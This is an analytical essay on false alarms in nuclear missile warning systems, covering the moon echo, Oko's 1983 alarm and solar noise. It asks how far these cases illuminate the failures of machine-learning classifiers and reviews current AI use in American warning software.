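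A second sensor adds much less evidence if one cause can set off both. In the earlier example, two independent alarms raised the chance of an attack to about 91 per cent. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, the second alarm multiplies the odds by about 10 instead of 999, and the chance of an attack is about 9 per cent.

The sun can interfere with both satellites and radars. A solar radio burst could blind a radar just when officers needed it to check a satellite report. An empty radar screen is evidence against an attack only if the radar is working and any missiles would already be in view.

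Sensors can also share a weakness in the communication links that carry their reports. In November 1961, Strategic Air Command lost several supposedly independent connections to NORAD at once, and bomber crews started their engines. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation explains that all the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. A B-52 flying near Thule contacted the radar site by radio and reported that there had been no attack. This was an independent check because the bomber's radio didn't use the relay station.

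### Could a program supply the context?

Some of the officers' reasoning would be easy to automate. Chatham House notes that programmers could include the number of incoming missiles in a warning algorithm, but doubts that they could anticipate every situation. A current language model wouldn't need a separate rule for each situation. It could look up where a foreign leader was, check whether the moon was rising and generate the objection that a country is unlikely to start a war with only five missiles.

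Such a model would be hard to test. The 1960 and 1983 alarms are famous, so a model might label them false only because its training data included how they ended. The model would also have to weigh each fact, and there is no record of nuclear attacks to check those weights against. At Fort Shafter, a model with access to the flight schedule and the radio could have made the same mistake as Tyler.

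Sankaran proposes a narrower use, in which an algorithm looks for evidence that an alarm is false and presents it to people under great pressure to believe the alarm. He suggests training it on past false alarms, but if every example is a false alarm, a program can get a perfect score by always answering "false". Adding recordings of real launches would help, with the same limits that apply to an anomaly detector.

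Such a program would be safer if, instead of a verdict, it gave officers explanations they could check. For moon echoes, it could give the moon's position and predict that the echoes would move with it. For glint, it could calculate the sun's angle and name a satellite that should detect nothing. At Opana, it could have suggested the B-17s as the source of the echoes and listed their expected number and direction, which would have given Tyler a reason to ask Lockard for more details.

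## How far the comparison with machine learning holds

Anyone who treats the moon echo as a lesson about machine learning is relying on an analogy. Written out as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. A warning system sorts its inputs under design assumptions.
2. The moon, the aurora, solar noise, birds and sunlit clouds fell outside those assumptions.
3. The system's output did not show that they had.
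4. Learned classifiers also sort inputs under assumptions, meet inputs that fall outside them, and give no sign of it.
5. So the old cases tell us something about learned classifiers.

The outline is reasonable, but the claims about the natural signals and the output are only partly true. The word "something" in the conclusion could mean very little or a lot.

### Did a radar have a training distribution?

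The old warning systems relied on assumptions, such as the DEW Line's figure of 300 knots for a bomber's speed. A sceptic could object that an assumption isn't a training distribution, and that the DEW Line's alarm had no training examples. On this view, calling the moon "out-of-distribution" at Thule is only a figure of speech.

Engineers did fit part of the alarm to data. Naka and Ward describe a procedure for setting the noise level and the threshold, which Naka wrote up in a manual. The meter that rang the bell also displayed the receiver's noise, so whoever set up the equipment could adjust the gain to get the intended rates of detection and false alarms. A test unit supplied artificial signals. This was training on a very small scale, with one setting fitted to the receiver's own noise.

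That answer covers the threshold. When an aurora or a solar burst raises the background above the alarm threshold, the input distribution has literally shifted. But engineers took their idea of a bomber from what they knew about aircraft, and the rule at Thule that echoes come from nearby wasn't based on data. The moon echo is closer to a mistake in a classifier's specification, such as leaving out a class, which an engineer can make before collecting any examples.

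### Signals the designers expected

Engineers knew about birds, the aurora and sunlit clouds and took measures against all three, so it is too simple to say that the natural signals fell outside the design. Foresight sometimes prevented false alarms, as when the DEW Line's alarm was given a circuit that blocked signals from the directions of neighbouring friendly radars, which would otherwise have set it off.

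A defender of the argument can restate the claim more carefully. Even where designers had thought of the source, the signal contradicted some particular assumption about how it would look to the sensor. That version is more accurate, but it also makes the five cases less alike:

| Phenomenon | What the sensor registered | Assumption that failed | Known beforehand? | Best-fitting kind of shift | Repair |
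|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon (1960) | Strong echoes at a false, much shorter range | No detectable echo comes from beyond the radar's longest unambiguous range | Yes, but apparently not to the designers | Out-of-distribution input from a new class | Receivers that changed frequency before the moon's echo arrived |
| Aurora | Echoes over a wide area, some as fast as aircraft | Clutter stands still or moves slowly | Yes | Covariate shift, if the input is the signal relative to its surroundings | Adaptive thresholds and tracking, which help only partly |
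| Solar radio noise (1942, 1967, 2015) | Raised noise or ghost aircraft towards the sun | Noise stays near its usual level, or comes from a jammer | Not in 1942, but yes by 1967 | The same as for the aurora | Solar monitoring and better filtering, which can't recover every hidden target |
| Birds (Flutter radar) | Doppler shifts like those of slow aircraft | A speed filter can remove birds and keep aircraft | Yes | None, because the classes overlap | None that worked, and the radars went out of use |
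| Sunlight on clouds (1983) | Infrared brightening near the earth's edge | The viewing angle and the air keep reflected sunlight out | Yes, but not this combination | None, because it was probably a rare case in a stable distribution | A second viewing angle and new filtering software |

For the last repair, Wikipedia's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident* (2003) credits cross-checks against a geostationary satellite, while Russia Matters mentions a rewritten program. Forden and colleagues describe both.

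Of the five, only the moon is a clear example of an input the designers had not planned for. The birds and the sunlit clouds are poor examples of distribution shift.

### Evidence outside the alarm

The systems did produce signs that something was wrong. At Thule there were no impact predictions, and in 1983 the operators' visual picture showed no launch. Only the alarm level and the reliability grade, the outputs that required a response, lacked such signs.

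This makes the old systems more like learned classifiers, whose raw scores and features can contain evidence that the final label leaves out. Engineers can sometimes use that evidence if they keep it.

Learned classifiers also vary in how well they indicate that they may be wrong. Some newer image models even become better calibrated under distribution shift, but detectors of unfamiliar inputs still do badly when those inputs resemble the training data. A fair version of the fourth premise is that learned classifiers often give no sign that an input is unfamiliar, especially when it resembles something they know.

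### Would more data have cured it?

One objection to the comparison is that a rule-based system may need a redesign after a failure, while a learned one may need only more examples. This is largely right for the moon echoes. A few moonrises would have supplied a thousand or more of them, and a classifier given whole tracks could probably have learned quickly to tell them from missiles.

A learned system would still have needed data from the first moonrise, which set off the alarm. More recordings would not have helped it distinguish birds from aircraft when their echoes were identical. The 1983 reflection was probably so rare that the satellites could have collected data for a long time without recording another one.

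A less obvious difficulty is that the labels can be wrong. In February 1942 some of the people who saw the solar noise would have labelled it as German jamming, and scientists in the 1950s attributed the echoes of migrating birds to the weather. A classifier trained on those labels would have learned the same mistakes, and a test set labelled by the same people would not have revealed them.

More data therefore works best when a signal recurs often, someone has identified it, and the sensor measures something that sets it apart from the target. Moon echoes met all three conditions after the first night at Thule.

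### What a few incidents can show

A few famous incidents aren't enough to estimate a failure rate. People retell an alarm because it was frightening and had a neat cause, and they rarely hear about the many that a crew dismissed in a minute. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* gives a figure of about 1,200 false alarms for each real missile launch, and C4ISRNET reports that Space Force crews track thousands of potential missile incidents a month. At 3,000 a month, a crew would deal with 36,000 in a year, compared with a handful of famous cases in more than sixty years.

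One well-understood case can still refute a general claim. The false alarm at Thule shows that a system with a good model of missiles can raise an alarm about something else. The cases also suggest tests for a learned classifier. Engineers can feed it a strong echo from beyond its assumed range, raise the background across half of its field of view, or combine two conditions that appeared only separately in its training data.

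I think the evidence supports only a modest conclusion. The old cases show ways a classifier can fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often a learned one will fail in those ways.

### What learned systems add

Unlike the DEW Line's alarm, a trained network has no figure for aircraft speed that an engineer can look up and change. Engineers can read every weight and still not know whether the network relies on an echo's speed, its strength or some quirk of the recording equipment. Interpretability research can identify some of what a network represents, but not yet all of it.

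The difference between a designed radar system and a trained network matters more after a failure than before one. Nobody at Thule seems to have written down the assumption that detectable echoes come from nearby, so nobody could have looked it up beforehand. Once the moon had set off the alarm, engineers could work out the cause from the system's design. With a network, they would have to experiment, for example by changing only an echo's speed and checking whether the label changed.

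Learned systems are also sensitive to the choice of training data. A network can pick up patterns that no engineer would have written into a rule. If most recordings of real launches came from one satellite and most false alarms from another, the network could score well by recognising each satellite's noise, then fail when the satellites changed places. The ratio of false alarms to launches matters too. With 1,200 false alarms for each launch, a program that labelled everything "false" would be 99.9 per cent accurate but would not detect any launches.

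Retraining can undo earlier fixes because it changes many weights at once. Suppose a network gets 9,500 of 10,000 test signals right and its retrained replacement gets 9,600. If their mistakes are independent, the new network corrects 480 old errors and makes 380 new ones. Networks trained on similar data share many mistakes, so there would probably be fewer new errors in practice. But engineers can't tell from the higher total whether the new errors include moon echoes.

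Hand-built filters can also interfere with one another, though engineers can usually switch them off one at a time. For a network, engineers can keep a permanent collection of known false alarms and test the network on it after every update. They can also put a rule, like the glint test in fire-detection software, outside the network, where retraining can't alter it. Both precautions work only for signals that someone has already recognised.

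### Who draws the comparison, and why

The AI Incident Database records the 1983 alarm as *Incident 27*. The entry describes Oko as an AI system that used "image recognition". It lists "Limited Dataset" and "Black Swan Event" among the known technical failures, and "Generalization Failure" as a possible one.

No machine learning is known to have been involved, although these labels suggest a model trained on too few examples. Podvig's account mentions only a computer algorithm. The entry also lists "All Life on Earth" as allegedly harmed, although it classifies the event as a near miss, and it places the clouds over North Dakota instead of Montana. Most of its 27 reports are articles about Petrov from 2017 to 2019, so their number reflects his fame more than the strength of the evidence.

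The alarm belongs in a general collection of automated judgement failures, but it would be a mistake to count it as a failure of machine learning.

Writers on nuclear command also use the 1983 Oko alarm to warn about future systems. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) contrasts rule-based systems, which make consistent decisions, with neural networks, whose decisions are hard to explain. Messmer then cites the alarm to show how dangerous a false positive could be, and argues that nuclear-armed states should discuss the limits of AI. The example doesn't fit this contrast well, because Oko was, as far as anyone knows, a rule-based system. Consistency didn't prevent its error, and a consistent system would repeat it whenever the same signal returned.

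Messmer's point about explanation is stronger. Petrov knew the software well enough to distrust its top reliability grade. An officer relying on a neural network might have no similar reason to doubt it.

*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point with a fictional American sergeant in 2028. New machine-learning tools have cut him off from the raw sensor data he used to check, and he has less than two minutes to assess and report a warning. The article uses the story to argue that a president should be able to order a delayed retaliation that could be cancelled if the warning proved false.

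Falcone and colleagues also argue that missile launches are too rare to provide enough training data, so engineers will have to simulate them from intelligence about foreign weapons. A system trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles might then misclassify a new North Korean one. The argument is stronger for nuclear attacks than for launches in general, since satellites have recorded many tests and conventional strikes. The North Korean example also involves an unfamiliar target, whereas the natural false alarms came from things that were not targets.

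Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, describes the Defense Support Program's automatic recognition of missile plumes as a precursor to modern pattern recognition, but considers today's AI so much faster and broader that its safest role is harder to judge. The paper aims to guide the modernisation of American nuclear command, and it recommends systems that can explain their assessments and that outsiders can audit.

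### Machine learning in missile warning in 2025 and 2026

The clearest public claim about machine learning in a warning system now in use concerns FORGE, the new ground software for American warning satellites. On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted for operational use a version with new data processing. SciTec (2025), which developed the processing, says it includes "AI/ML throughout the stack" and makes the system more sensitive.

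Space Systems Command, which manages the programme, says the software processes sensor data better and detects threats faster. Space Operations Command, whose squadron uses it, calls it more automated. Neither announcement mentions AI or machine learning. The manufacturer says that learned components are in operational use, but the public can't tell whether they decide what counts as a missile or do something more routine.

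A Space Force colonel told a conference that AI was helping operators understand missile-warning data, though not perfectly (Forrester, 2024). *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites as it prepares to field a new warning architecture.

Northrop Grumman's False Track Reduction software is described in more detail, but it is less clear whether it is in service. Reim reports that it cuts false missile tracks from some of the Space-Based Infrared System's satellites by 80 per cent, and that operational use was due to start in 2025. Neither Reim nor C4ISRNET confirms that it started.

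If the 80 per cent reduction applied to all 1,200 false alarms for each launch, 240 would remain. That would save a lot of work, but the figure doesn't show how the software handles a rare reflection, or how often it marks a real missile as false. According to C4ISRNET, the company trained the software on real-world data and has to add new weapons to the training as they appear. The software is meant to show operators doubtful tracks and let them decide. A company director told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so some of the saving may disappear as sensors improve.

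Other projects are still plans or experiments. Hays reports that researchers are exploring AI to distinguish real threats from space debris and solar reflections. Mistaking solar reflections for threats is essentially the problem of 1983. The U.S. Space Force says it could build, for example, a tool to help warning crews identify a missile's type. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* says senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence.

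American policy keeps people in charge of nuclear decisions. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, and quotes the head of Strategic Command promising in 2025 to keep a human "in the loop". Software could still filter the data first, which would affect the information the human uses to decide.

*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that would combine radar, satellite and intelligence data into "confidence-scored alerts". The software should produce results within five seconds, preferably two, and the alerts could go to analysts or directly to automated systems. Peck doesn't report what the score would measure. If it is the probability that a threat is real, the software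 needs a base rate for attacks. Sunlight on a cloud could still get a high score if the score only measures how well a signal matches a stored pattern.
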